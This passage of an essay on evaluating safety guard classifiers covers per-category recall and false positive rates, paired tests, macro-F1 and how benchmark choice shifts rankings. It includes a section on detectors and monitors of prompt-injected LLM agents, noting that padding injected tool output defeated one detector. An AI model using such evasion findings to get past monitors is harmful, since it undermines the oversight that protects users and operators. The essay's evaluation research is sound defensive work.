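*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) uses an F1 score that gives more weight to classes with more examples, because benign queries are more common in real use. This weighting makes sense for harmful and benign classes, but using it across categories of harm would again hide the self-harm failure.

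### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

A per-category delta is the change in recall or FPR within one category between two versions. Both versions should run on the same prompts, with thresholds chosen by the same rule, so that neither gains recall merely by flagging more. The prompts shouldn't come from a list of the old version's misses, because the new version can't do worse than the old one on those.

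Running both versions on the same prompts lets the evaluator count gains and losses. The self-harm result might break down like this:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 18 | 27 |
| Old version misses | 2 | 3 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 21 prompts on which the versions agree. If neither version were better, each of the other 29 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 2 to 27 is then about 1 in 600,000. An approximate 95% interval for the change in recall is

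(gains − losses)/n ± 1.96 × √[gains + losses − (gains − losses)²/n] / n

For self-harm, this gives a fall of 50 points, plus or minus 16. For fraud, eight gains and five losses would produce the 2-point rise in the first table, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 58% of the time.

Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose an update lowers recall in a category from 90% to 85% by losing 7% of the prompts and gaining 2%. An evaluator needs about 280 shared prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, or about 680 per version if each version runs on its own sample. The list of losses is useful even when recall doesn't change. If an update produces 20 gains and 20 losses, recall stays the same, but 20 requests that the old version blocked now get through.

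Checking many categories produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, testing eight independent categories at the 5% level gives up to a 34% chance of at least one apparent change, and testing 23 gives up to 69%. Holm's method corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the p-values of the k categories, compares the smallest with 5%/k, the next with 5%/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If only one category is tested, six losses and no gains count as a significant change. If eight are tested, the one with the smallest p-value needs nine losses and no gains.

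The correction also makes real failures harder to detect. A warning about self-harm in the uncorrected results is therefore a good reason to test more self-harm prompts before a release, even if the warning disappears after the correction.

Published comparisons often leave out how many prompts account for a change in a category's score. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* compares LR-Guard with the earlier guard Arbiter in 14 categories. LR-Guard's F1 is the same in nine, higher in three and slightly lower in two. This tally doesn't show whether the two falls came from a couple of prompts or from dozens.

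### Fourteen guards on eight categories

Real guards' results vary between categories almost as much as those of the invented update. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 examples, 43,393 of them harmful, in eight categories. The table shows results for five of the guards in five of the categories. The last column gives FPRs calculated from the published recall and precision.

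| Guard | Overall recall | Violence | Self-harm | Harassment | Profanity | Threats | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 72.6% | 46% |
| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 84.1% | 88.4% | 76.1% | 76.6% | 23.8% | 24% |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 18.6% | 41.6% | 89.5% | 92.3% | 44.2% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 69.7% | 96.0% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 34.3% | 12% |
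| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 80.7% | 81.5% | 18.6% | 12.1% | 20.5% | 11% |

DuoGuard and EthicalEye have similar overall recall, but DuoGuard catches more than four times as many of the examples about violence. Llama Guard 4 misses two thirds of all harmful examples but fewer than one fifth of those about violence or self-harm. A company worried mainly about self-harm would rank these guards differently from one that wants to remove swearing.

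Only 173 of the harmful examples, or 0.4%, concern self-harm. A guard could miss all of them and lose 0.4 points of overall recall. The other categories' weights are unclear, because the published category counts add up to 78,380, far more than the number of harmful examples. Weighting Qwen Guard's category results by those counts gives a recall of 81.9%, not the reported 84.0%.

Some of the differences between categories may be differences between sources. All the self-harm examples come from BeaverTails, a hand-labelled collection, while most of the profanity and threats come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text from the web. EthicalEye has a recall of 71.5% on RealToxicityPrompts and 30.8% on BeaverTails, while Llama Guard 4 has 22.0% and 63.1%. Comparing the guards on violence examples from each source separately would help show whether the subject or the source matters more.

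The benign examples are a bigger limitation. All 35,938 come from RealToxicityPrompts, and none has a category label that would let readers calculate a false positive rate (FPR) for, say, harmless questions about self-harm. Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall, arguing that missed harm is worse than a false alarm, and Qwen Guard comes first. The ranking doesn't account for its 46% FPR, so a guard that flagged every example would also come first.

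That 46% was also measured mostly on borderline examples, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic. An example counts as benign if its automatic toxicity score is at most 0.5, and the published counts for other cut-offs show that 79% of the benign examples score above 0.3. On the rest, Qwen Guard's FPR works out at about 25%. The score averages the toxicity of a prompt with that of the text that follows it, but the guards were tested on prompts alone, so some apparent errors may be reasonable classifications of the prompt.

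Much of Qwen Guard's lead comes from the researchers counting its middle label, "controversial", as harmful. If they counted it as benign, Qwen Guard's recall would fall to 46.8%, putting it tenth, and its FPR would fall to about 7%.

### Llama Guard from version to version

An update to a real guard can resemble the invented one. POLY-GUARD, by Kang and colleagues, gives F1 scores for 23 risk categories drawn from Instagram's policies. The average rose from 0.575 for Llama Guard 3 8B to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4, but the score fell in ten of the categories.

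| Category | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats and incitement | 0.679 | 0.554 | −0.125 |
| Human trafficking | 0.700 | 0.592 | −0.108 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.050 |
| Graphic violence | 0.311 | 0.546 | +0.235 |
| Platform abuse | 0.217 | 0.440 | +0.223 |
| Memorial accounts of dead users | 0.342 | 0.503 | +0.161 |
| Average of all 23 | 0.575 | 0.605 | +0.030 |

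The average gives the rules on memorial accounts as much weight as those on child sexual exploitation, so a gain on the first can offset an equal loss on the second. Few safety teams would accept that exchange if they saw it in a table.

A single guard's scores vary even more between categories. ShieldGemma 9B scores 0.859 on harassment of protected groups and 0.000 on identity misrepresentation. Llama Guard's score on misinformation rose from 0.045 in the first version to 0.692 in the fourth. The benchmark has roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, so a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 score of about 0.667. Llama Guard 4 scores below that in 17 of the 23 categories.

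The researchers also publish recall for whole fields, which helps to tell missed harm from extra false positives:

| Field | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging on social media | 36.3% | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| Finance | 82.8% | 49.0% | 60.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 86.2% | 69.8% | 75.9% |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 60.2% | 24.5% | 3.4% |

The finance results show why the threshold rule matters. Llama Guard 2 has by far the highest recall on finance, but its F1 is only 0.646, which suggests that it also flagged well over half of the benign examples. Part of the later fall in recall therefore comes from the guard flagging fewer examples overall. On GDPR, F1 fell with recall, from 0.644 to 0.060, so Llama Guard 4 now misses almost all of these violations.

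### False positives by category

The FPR should also be broken down by category. In the worked update, the number of false positives stayed at 50, but they could be on different examples. If 30 of them were now among 40 questions from people worried about a suicidal friend, the classifier would be blocking three quarters of those questions, and the overall FPR would still be 5%.

NotInject results can be broken down by the number of trigger words in each harmless sentence. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight content moderation guards on NotInject, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. Each column below covers 113 sentences.

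| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% (2) | 5.3% (6) | 10.6% (12) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% (0) | 0.9% (1) | 3.5% (4) |
| WildGuard | 0.9% (1) | 0.9% (1) | 2.7% (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 2.7% (3) |
| NemoGuard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 1.8% (2) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0.9% (1) |
| ShieldGemma | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

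Granite Guardian's overall false positive rate on NotInject is 5.9%, but the rate is six times as high for prompts with three trigger words as for prompts with one. The 95% Wilson interval is 0.5% to 6.2% with one trigger word and 6.2% to 17.6% with three, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. For WildGuard, the difference between one false positive and three is too small to establish a trend.

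McNemar's test doesn't apply here, because Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write different sentences for each number of trigger words. Sentences with three trigger words may also be longer or stranger, which could cause some of the extra errors. A paired test would require adding trigger words to the same sentence one at a time.

A classifier's performance in one benign category is a poor predictor of its performance in another. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of NotInject's 339 sentences but 12% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, which include questions such as how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5% of the same prompts.

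### What macro-F1 reveals and what it averages away

The usual remedy for unequal categories is macro-F1, which gives each category the same weight. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) made it their main measure in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts in seven categories, then used those labels to train small classifiers that can run without a graphics processor. They tested the classifiers against independent labels, using a main set of 1,176 harmful prompts and a separate set of 600 benign ones.

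| Model | Physical harm | Hate and defamation | Self-harm | Harmful advice | Macro-F1, all seven | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.775 | 0.513 | 0.684 | 0.416 | 0.556 | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.610 | 0.634 | 0.616 | 0.407 | 0.545 | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.698 | 0.463 | 0.542 | 0.419 | 0.503 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 0.703 | 0.482 | 0.671 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.663 | 0.294 | 0.499 | 20.7% |

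Macro-F1 shows weaknesses in small categories that a pooled score would hide. Harmful advice has only 76 of the 1,176 prompts but counts for a seventh of the score. In a training experiment with another small model, the researchers stopped giving extra weight to rare categories. F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and macro-F1 fell with it, from 0.422 to 0.251.

Two models with the same macro-F1 can have opposite strengths. The two Llama Guards have macro-F1 scores within about 0.01 of each other, but the larger one is much better on physical harm and much worse on hate and defamation. Qwen2.5 and DistilBERT have even closer macro-F1 scores but differ by 0.13 on self-harm. In the worked update, the equal-weight average of the recalls does fall, from 90% to 80.3%, which is a useful warning. However, it would fall by the same amount if recall had dropped to 80.3% in every category, which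 would be a very different problem.

In this study, macro-F1 also doesn't measure false alarms on benign prompts, because the main test set contains no benign prompts. A false positive for a category in that set is a harmful prompt that belongs to another category. DistilBERT and MiniLM have nearly the same macro-F1, but MiniLM flags twice as many benign prompts. A simple word-frequency model has the highest macro-F1 of all the small classifiers, 0.529, but also the highest false positive rate on benign prompts, 25.2%.

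The software can set a separate threshold for each category, but da Cruz Filho and colleagues left them all at 0.5 because their development set of 1,585 prompts was entirely harmful. Tuning on it would have lowered the thresholds to catch more harm, with no penalty for flagging benign text. Tuning on the 600 benign test prompts would have spoiled the FPR measurement, but they could have set aside other benign prompts for this purpose.

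### Noise, taxonomies and wrong labels

A common objection to category results is that small categories are too noisy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) shows how such noise can affect a release rule. Under its rule, a classifier passes if its recall and FPR are each no more than 5 points worse than before the data changed, so recall must be at least 76.05%. The base classifier passed on one sample with 76.4% recall but failed on a smaller one with 72.3% (34 of 47 harmful items). Two more correct answers on the smaller sample would have changed the result to a pass, and the 95% interval for its recall ran from 58% to 83%.

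Noisy results for a category should still be published, with intervals, while more examples are collected, because even a small sample can reveal a large failure. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation model had 93.3% precision on self-harm images but only 14.9% recall. The percentages match 14 detected images out of 94, which gives an interval of 9% to 24% for recall, so the sample is large enough to show that the model misses most of these images.

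Differences between taxonomies are harder to deal with. *LionGuard 2* (2025) maps the categories of other systems onto its own. It places OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors under "sexual", together with adult content, but BeaverTails' category for child abuse under "misconduct". A recall figure for "sexual content" can therefore include child abuse or leave it out, depending on the source. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had to drop 441 of 6,802 test prompts because they fitted none of the study's categories. They also did not compare their models with ShieldGemma or Granite Guardian, because the taxonomies differ too much.

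An evaluator can avoid most of this by ignoring the guard's category labels, sorting the test prompts into categories, and counting a prompt as caught if the guard flags it for any reason. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* does this for hate speech and stereotypes, where two of the systems have no matching category, by taking the highest score from any category. Low recall may mean the guard's policy never covered the subject, as could be the case for Llama Guard and GDPR. The evaluator should report this, but a company that relies on the guard is unprotected on that subject either way.

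If a product blocks every flagged prompt, a harmful prompt given the wrong harm category is still blocked. Counting any flag as a success, the small Qwen2.5 model blocked 70.8% of the harmful prompts across all the test prompts, which looks much better than a macro-F1 of 0.503. But most of the errors were harmful prompts that the models called safe. For harmful advice, recall was about 14% on the full benchmark, and the models usually called these prompts safe and only sometimes labelled them as illicit acts.

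The category label matters if the product responds differently to different harms. If a chatbot shows a crisis line for self-harm and a refusal for fraud, its developers need to know both the share of self-harm prompts flagged for any reason and the share flagged as self-harm.

### Minimum counts, the worst category and severity weights

A hundred harmful prompts per category is a reasonable minimum for publishing a percentage. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) uses this number for each of 11 categories. Ninety correct answers out of 100 give a confidence interval of 83% to 94%. Equal counts also make overall recall a plain average of the categories, so a category doesn't get more weight because its examples were easy to find. For a smaller category, such as the detector's six suspicious documents, the counts and interval are less misleading than a percentage.

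Comparing versions takes more prompts. About 300 per category, run on both versions, give a good chance of detecting a 5-point fall like the one calculated above. With 50 prompts, if the new version catches one that the old version missed and misses one that it caught, the margin of error is already 5.5 points, so a developer could not show that recall had stayed within a 5-point tolerance.

Each category also needs its own benign prompts on the same subject. BELLS-O has 300 benign prompts in total and deliberately excludes borderline cases. These prompts can reveal a high overall FPR, but not a tendency to flag harmless questions about one kind of harm.

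Worst-category recall, the lowest recall in any category, is the simplest way to reveal a failure in one category that an overall score can hide. It falls from 90% to 40% in the example update. It is biased downwards, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to fall below its true value. If a classifier's true recall were 90% in each of ten categories, with 50 prompts per category, the lowest measured recall would average about 83%. Evaluators should therefore report it with a confidence interval and avoid comparing it between benchmarks with different numbers of categories.

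Severity weights let a developer state which failures matter most:

severity-weighted recall = sum of (weight × recall) / sum of weights

With weights of 5 for violence and self-harm, 2 for hate and 1 for fraud, the update in the worked example lowers this measure from 90% to 73.5%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so a developer should fix them before seeing the results and also publish the recall for each category.

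Severity can vary within a category too. *BingoGuard* (2025) divides harmful replies into four levels and finds that guards generally detect the more severe ones better, though not always. Assigning these levels is difficult. GPT-4o, given five examples, reached a macro-F1 of only 54.3%, and a model trained for the task reached 78.2%. Automatic severity labels would therefore add errors, and people should check at least the labels for the most serious categories.

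## How the choice of benchmark changes scores and rankings

A guard's results can vary as much between benchmarks as between categories of harm. Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, maintains software that tests many guards with the same code, and it publishes the scores. The table combines its scores for *HarmAug-Guard*, a small classifier trained to imitate a much larger one, and *WildGuard*, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI.

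| Test | Measure | HarmAug-Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | FPR | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench | FPR | 28.8% | 78.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | F1 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| Aegis | F1 | 0.816 | 0.861 |
| JailbreakBench | F1 | 0.871 | 0.811 |
| WildGuardMix | F1 | 0.958 | 0.956 |

HarmAug-Guard's false positive rate is eight times as high on OR-Bench as on XSTest, although both benchmarks measure it on harmless prompts that sound risky. The records don't include sample sizes, but the rates are consistent with 9 flags on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 82 flags on 285 OR-Bench prompts. With those counts, the 95% intervals are 1.9% to 6.7% for XSTest and 23.8% to 34.3% for OR-Bench, so chance can't explain the difference.

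Which guard looks better also depends on the test. WildGuard flags fewer XSTest prompts than the other guard (probably 3 against 9, counts too small to be sure of the difference), but nearly three times as many OR-Bench prompts. It scores higher on Aegis and lower on JailbreakBench.

Mozilla.ai tries to prevent unfair comparisons. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, its software compares two scores only if they have the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and test code. But these records list every revision as "unspecified", so a reader can't tell whether the OR-Bench prompts come from the full benchmark or its hard subset.

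### Why one classifier gets different scores

Benchmarks disagree about what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) makes this easy to see, because it gives Qwen3Guard's F1 with the "controversial" label counted each way. These are the scores for the 8B model:

| Benchmark | "Controversial" counted as harmful | "Controversial" counted as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.914 | 0.760 |
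| OpenAI Moderation | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| ToxicChat | 0.689 | 0.828 |
| Mean of seven benchmarks | 0.862 | 0.863 |

The Qwen team reports a mean of 0.900 for this Qwen3Guard model, using whichever setting scores higher on each benchmark. The report discloses this, but a company has to pick one setting before it knows what users will send. With either setting fixed, the model's mean falls below the 0.870 of its rival PolyGuard-Qwen. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists the same Qwen3Guard model at 0.862, almost four points below the Qwen team's figure on the same benchmarks.

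The Qwen team suspects that the disagreement arises because some benchmarks treat borderline prompts as safe, on the assumption that the language model will answer them safely, while others treat them as prompts to block. ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, labels toxicity and jailbreak attempts separately. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that combining the two labels into one verdict causes disputes when the chatbot refused the jailbreak, because the attempt was harmful but the exchange as a whole was not.

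The gap is even wider when a test falls outside a classifier's purpose. HarmAug-Guard caught 31% of the attacks in Gandalf, a set of attempts to trick a language model into revealing a password. Prompt Guard 2, a detector built for such attacks, caught 97%, according to Mozilla.ai's record. But on another prompt injection set from the company deepset, HarmAug-Guard has the higher F1, at 0.39 compared with 0.24 for Prompt Guard 2.

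Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different test sets. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) uses only the 2,853 ToxicChat test examples that people labelled, of which 12.7% are harmful. Other evaluators use the full test set of about 5,100 examples, of which roughly 7% are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both versions would have an F1 of 0.80 on the smaller one and 0.70 on the larger.

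When a general-purpose language model does the classifying, the way its instructions are written can change which errors it makes. Hu asked models to answer (A) to flag a text and (B) to pass it, then swapped the letters. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap changed the model's main type of error from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse. Rewording the policy without swapping the letters did this only once.

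A classifier may have trained on data from the benchmark's own source. Mozilla.ai puts a warning beside WildGuard's score on WildGuardMix for this reason. The warning field is blank for HarmAug-Guard, which could mean there is no overlap or that nobody has checked. Hu reports results with known overlap separately from the rest.

### Disputed labels

Some apparent classifier errors are actually mistakes in the benchmark's labels. HaloGuard 1.0's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with the label on English benchmarks. They judged the label wrong in 731 cases and the guard wrong in 648, and left 41 undecided.

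The developers attributed 77% of the apparent misses to wrong labels, but only 3% of the apparent false positives. (The totals imply about 930 misses and 490 false positives.) The prompts labelled harmful included "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". After the corrections, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, its FPR fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, and its F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953.

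The examples are convincing, but the developers reviewed their own model's mistakes against their own written policy. A joke about men could reasonably count as harmful under a stricter policy. The developers also didn't correct the scores of rival guards, which were measured against the same labels, so the corrected score of 0.953 can't be compared with other guards' results.

They also reviewed only the prompts where the classifier and the label disagreed, which is a less obvious problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts labelled harmful are really benign. The classifier passes 50 of these and flags the rest. It also misses 45 of the 900 truly harmful prompts and flags 43 of 1,000 correctly labelled benign ones.

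| Labels used | Miss rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Corrected only where the classifier disagreed | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| All corrected | 5.0% | 8.5% |

Reviewing only the disagreements makes both rates look better, whereas reviewing everything shows that the FPR is twice what it seemed, because the 50 flags that matched a wrong label were false positives. HaloGuard 1.0 calls its corrected figures conservative because its review missed some errors, but that doesn't address this bias. Medical researchers call reviewing only the disagreements discrepancy analysis, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

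A fairer check samples examples without regard to any classifier's answer. Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 150 examples under each benchmark's policy, without seeing the existing labels. Their agreement with those labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.89 and 0.87. With equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, these values correspond to disagreement on about 6% of the labels.

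### Detectors of hijacked agents

A detector that works on one benchmark can also fail completely on another. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that use the record of an agent's tool calls to predict whether an injected instruction took control of the agent.

They began by auditing eleven earlier evaluations, including those of Agent-Sentry and DriftNet. In test sets with both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples, and no study varied that share. Six studies did not test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five did so only partially. Only one tested against attackers who adapt to the detector. The eleven came from a targeted search, which may have missed others.

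Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift's synthetic runs and on recorded AgentDojo runs by five language models. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

| Detector | What it reads | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Ten features, such as the length of tool outputs | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
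| Combined model | The same features and how often each tool occurs | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | The same features and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt version of DriftNet | Embeddings of each step's text | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-frequency model | The full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

The combined model has an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision would be low if attacks were rare. Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, and on the test data it caught 77.1% with a false positive rate of 19.2%. At those rates, if 2% of an organisation's agent runs were hijacked, the model would raise about 203 alarms per 1,000 runs and only about 15 would be real, a precision of 0.076.

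The combined model's precision depends heavily on which benign runs the evaluator includes. The model flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if the benign set contained only ordinary runs and 0.039 if it contained only hard negatives.

The ranking of the three models changed when the researchers made tools unfamiliar by hiding a growing share of their names at test time. With every tool familiar, the sequence model came first, the combined model second and the behaviour model third. With none familiar, the order reversed, and the behaviour model scored 0.830, the combined model 0.787 and the sequence model 0.674. The ranking changed when somewhere between 78% and 48% of tool calls involved a familiar tool, so an organisation where half the tools are new could pick the wrong detector if it relied on the benchmark.

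The sequence model failed because its special input for unknown tools was never used in training, so it never learned to handle that input. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely solved this. With this change, the model scored 0.943 when all tools were familiar and 0.794 when none were. Its false positive rate stayed at or below 7%, whereas the original model's had risen from 4.5% to 73.7%. A similar test on recorded AgentDojo runs did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the two simpler models.

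The trained detectors did worse when moved from AgentDrift to AgentDojo, where they all scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. But the last column of the table shows that most of them can find attacks in AgentDojo when trained on it.

Both benchmarks contain text that gives away whether a run was attacked. The token "2026" occurs in 74% of AgentDrift's benign training runs but in 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in no benign run, so a simple search for them has an AUROC of 0.998. AgentDrift's reuse of worlds seems to have little effect on these detectors. Abbasi and colleagues found no detectable fall in AUROC when they kept each world on one side of the split.

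An attacker could exploit such clues. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected tool output cut the combined model's recall on AgentDrift from 77% to 3%, because the model had learned to associate short outputs with attacks. The researchers didn't test whether the longer injections would still work against the agent.

One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. It is a prompt that gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the tool outputs, and has the model judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark, but Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated these scores.

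Even with a good ranking, a classifier could raise too many false alarms to be useful. Under its released decision rule, the Llama version flagged 90.0% of compromised AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of benign ones. If 2% of runs were compromised, its precision would be 0.096. The Claude version flagged only 3.8% of benign AgentDojo runs, which would give a precision of 0.32 at the same prevalence. On AgentDrift, it flagged 31.3% of benign runs, and its precision would fall to 0.054.

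The study covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction. They differ in their tools, their attacks, the models that produced the runs and even the definition of a compromised run, so nobody can say which difference defeated the trained detectors. Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations:

1. Report AUROC together with precision at stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%.
2. Describe the benign examples behind every precision figure, and give the FPR for each type of benign run and the recall for each type of attack.
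3. State how many of the test's tool calls involve tools seen in training, and include a test with many new ones.
4. Fix thresholds without using test data, and report how they perform on each test set.
5. Include a simple text-based detector for comparison, and alter any clue that an attacker controls.
6. Accompany every test on a new benchmark with one in which the detector trains on that benchmark.
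7. Test released monitors in the same way, using their own decision rules.

### A headline average

Many comparisons deal with conflicting benchmarks by averaging them. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks guards by their mean F1 on WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450). The company partnered on the work with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards compared. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, and it publishes the prompts it used.

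The three datasets have equal weight in the average so that ToxicChat doesn't dominate through its size. One XSTest prompt therefore counts as much as eleven from ToxicChat. The datasets still don't have equal influence, because F1 is more sensitive to false positives when harmful prompts are rare. For a guard with 90% recall and a 5% FPR on both sets, cutting the FPR to 2% would raise F1 by 0.13 on ToxicChat but by only 0.02 on XSTest. A lower FPR on XSTest therefore barely changes the average, even though XSTest is included to measure over-refusal.

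Some guards also need a written policy, which Artificial Analysis wrote. The policy for ShieldGemma covers more than the four categories the model's developers advertise, so the model's score partly reflects how well it handles an unfamiliar task. WildGuard has an advantage on WildGuardTest because its developers trained it on that benchmark's companion data.

Artificial Analysis addresses much of this by also publishing charts of recall and the share of safe prompts allowed, including results for each dataset. Readers learn far more from these charts than from the average alone.

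Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 38% use definitions based on an established framework, regulation or standard, and 34% list the risks they leave out. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 benchmarks and found that the label "F1" can refer to different positive classes, different numbers of classes and different units, such as a prompt or a single factual claim. The catalogue doesn't include a count of the benchmarks with this problem. Both reviews cover AI safety benchmarks in general, so the percentages may differ for benchmarks that test classifiers.

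### A sensitivity report

A sensitivity report shows how far a ranking depends on the evaluator's choices. It starts by listing every guard's score on every benchmark. The table uses figures from the Qwen3Guard report for a small example with three guards. It gives F1 scores, with each guard's rank in brackets, and Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counts as harmful.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard 8B | WildGuard | NemoGuard |
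|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.688 (3) | 0.721 (2) | 0.810 (1) |
| Aegis | 0.914 (1) | 0.894 (2) | 0.814 (3) |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.861 (2) | 0.807 (3) | 0.868 (1) |
| ToxicChat | 0.689 (3) | 0.708 (2) | 0.756 (1) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.995 (joint 1) | 0.995 (joint 1) | 0.985 (3) |
| HarmBench | 1.000 (1) | 0.989 (2) | 0.752 (3) |
| WildGuardTest | 0.889 (joint 1) | 0.889 (joint 1) | 0.816 (3) |

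The next step is to recalculate the average with each benchmark removed in turn, with different weights, and without benchmarks known to share a source with a guard's training data. WildGuard was trained on data from the same source as WildGuardTest, and NemoGuard on data from the same source as Aegis 2.0. The Qwen team describes its 1.19 million training examples only in general terms, so Qwen3Guard's overlap has to be listed as unknown.

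| Benchmarks included | Qwen3Guard 8B | WildGuard | NemoGuard | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, equal weights | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.829 | Qwen3Guard |
| Without HarmBench | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.842 | NemoGuard |
| Without Aegis 2.0 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.822 | WildGuard |
| Half the weight on ToxicChat | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.798 | NemoGuard |
| Without Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.823 | WildGuard |

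Removing any one of the other five benchmarks leaves the original order unchanged. But each guard comes first under some reasonable choice, and several of the gaps are small enough to be sampling noise, so these scores don't establish a winner. Qwen3Guard's setting matters more than any of these choices. With "controversial" counted as benign, Qwen3Guard would lead the ToxicChat-weighted comparison with 0.848.

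The report can also show why a guard's rank changes. NemoGuard rises from last to first when HarmBench is excluded. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so NemoGuard's F1 of 0.752 there corresponds to a recall of about 60%. A company would do better to look closely at the requests NemoGuard misses than to drop HarmBench.

Removing one benchmark does not always change which model ranks first. In the HaloGuard 1.0 developers' comparison of ten guards on seven benchmarks, the larger HaloGuard model has the highest average whichever benchmark is removed, although it ranks sixth on Aegis. Hu's ranking of five general-purpose models also stays the same when any one of seven benchmarks is removed. Those models' macro-F1 scores range widely, from 0.44 to 0.82, so their order is less likely to change.

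This example uses only F1 for brevity, but an evaluator with access to the counts should build the same tables for recall and the false positive rate. Otherwise, differences between benchmarks in the prevalence of harmful examples will affect the ranks.

### When benchmarks should disagree

Rankings can differ between benchmarks without anything being wrong with the benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four benchmarks rank twelve models. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was only 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings and four random rankings would average 0.25. The benchmarks test agent behaviours as different as resisting injections and pursuing a goal by improper means, so a model may well be good at one and bad at another. Wang and colleagues, whose audit compared three agent-safety benchmarks, including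 R-Judge and AgentHarm, likewise conclude that disagreement between benchmarks of different behaviours doesn't invalidate any of them.

A children's education service may want a classifier that follows the strict policy behind Aegis, while a fiction-writing app may be better served by the looser policy behind OpenAI Moderation. Averaging a classifier's scores on the two benchmarks doesn't show how well it suits either product. Mozilla.ai argues in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* that evaluation has to be specific to the context, language, task and domain.

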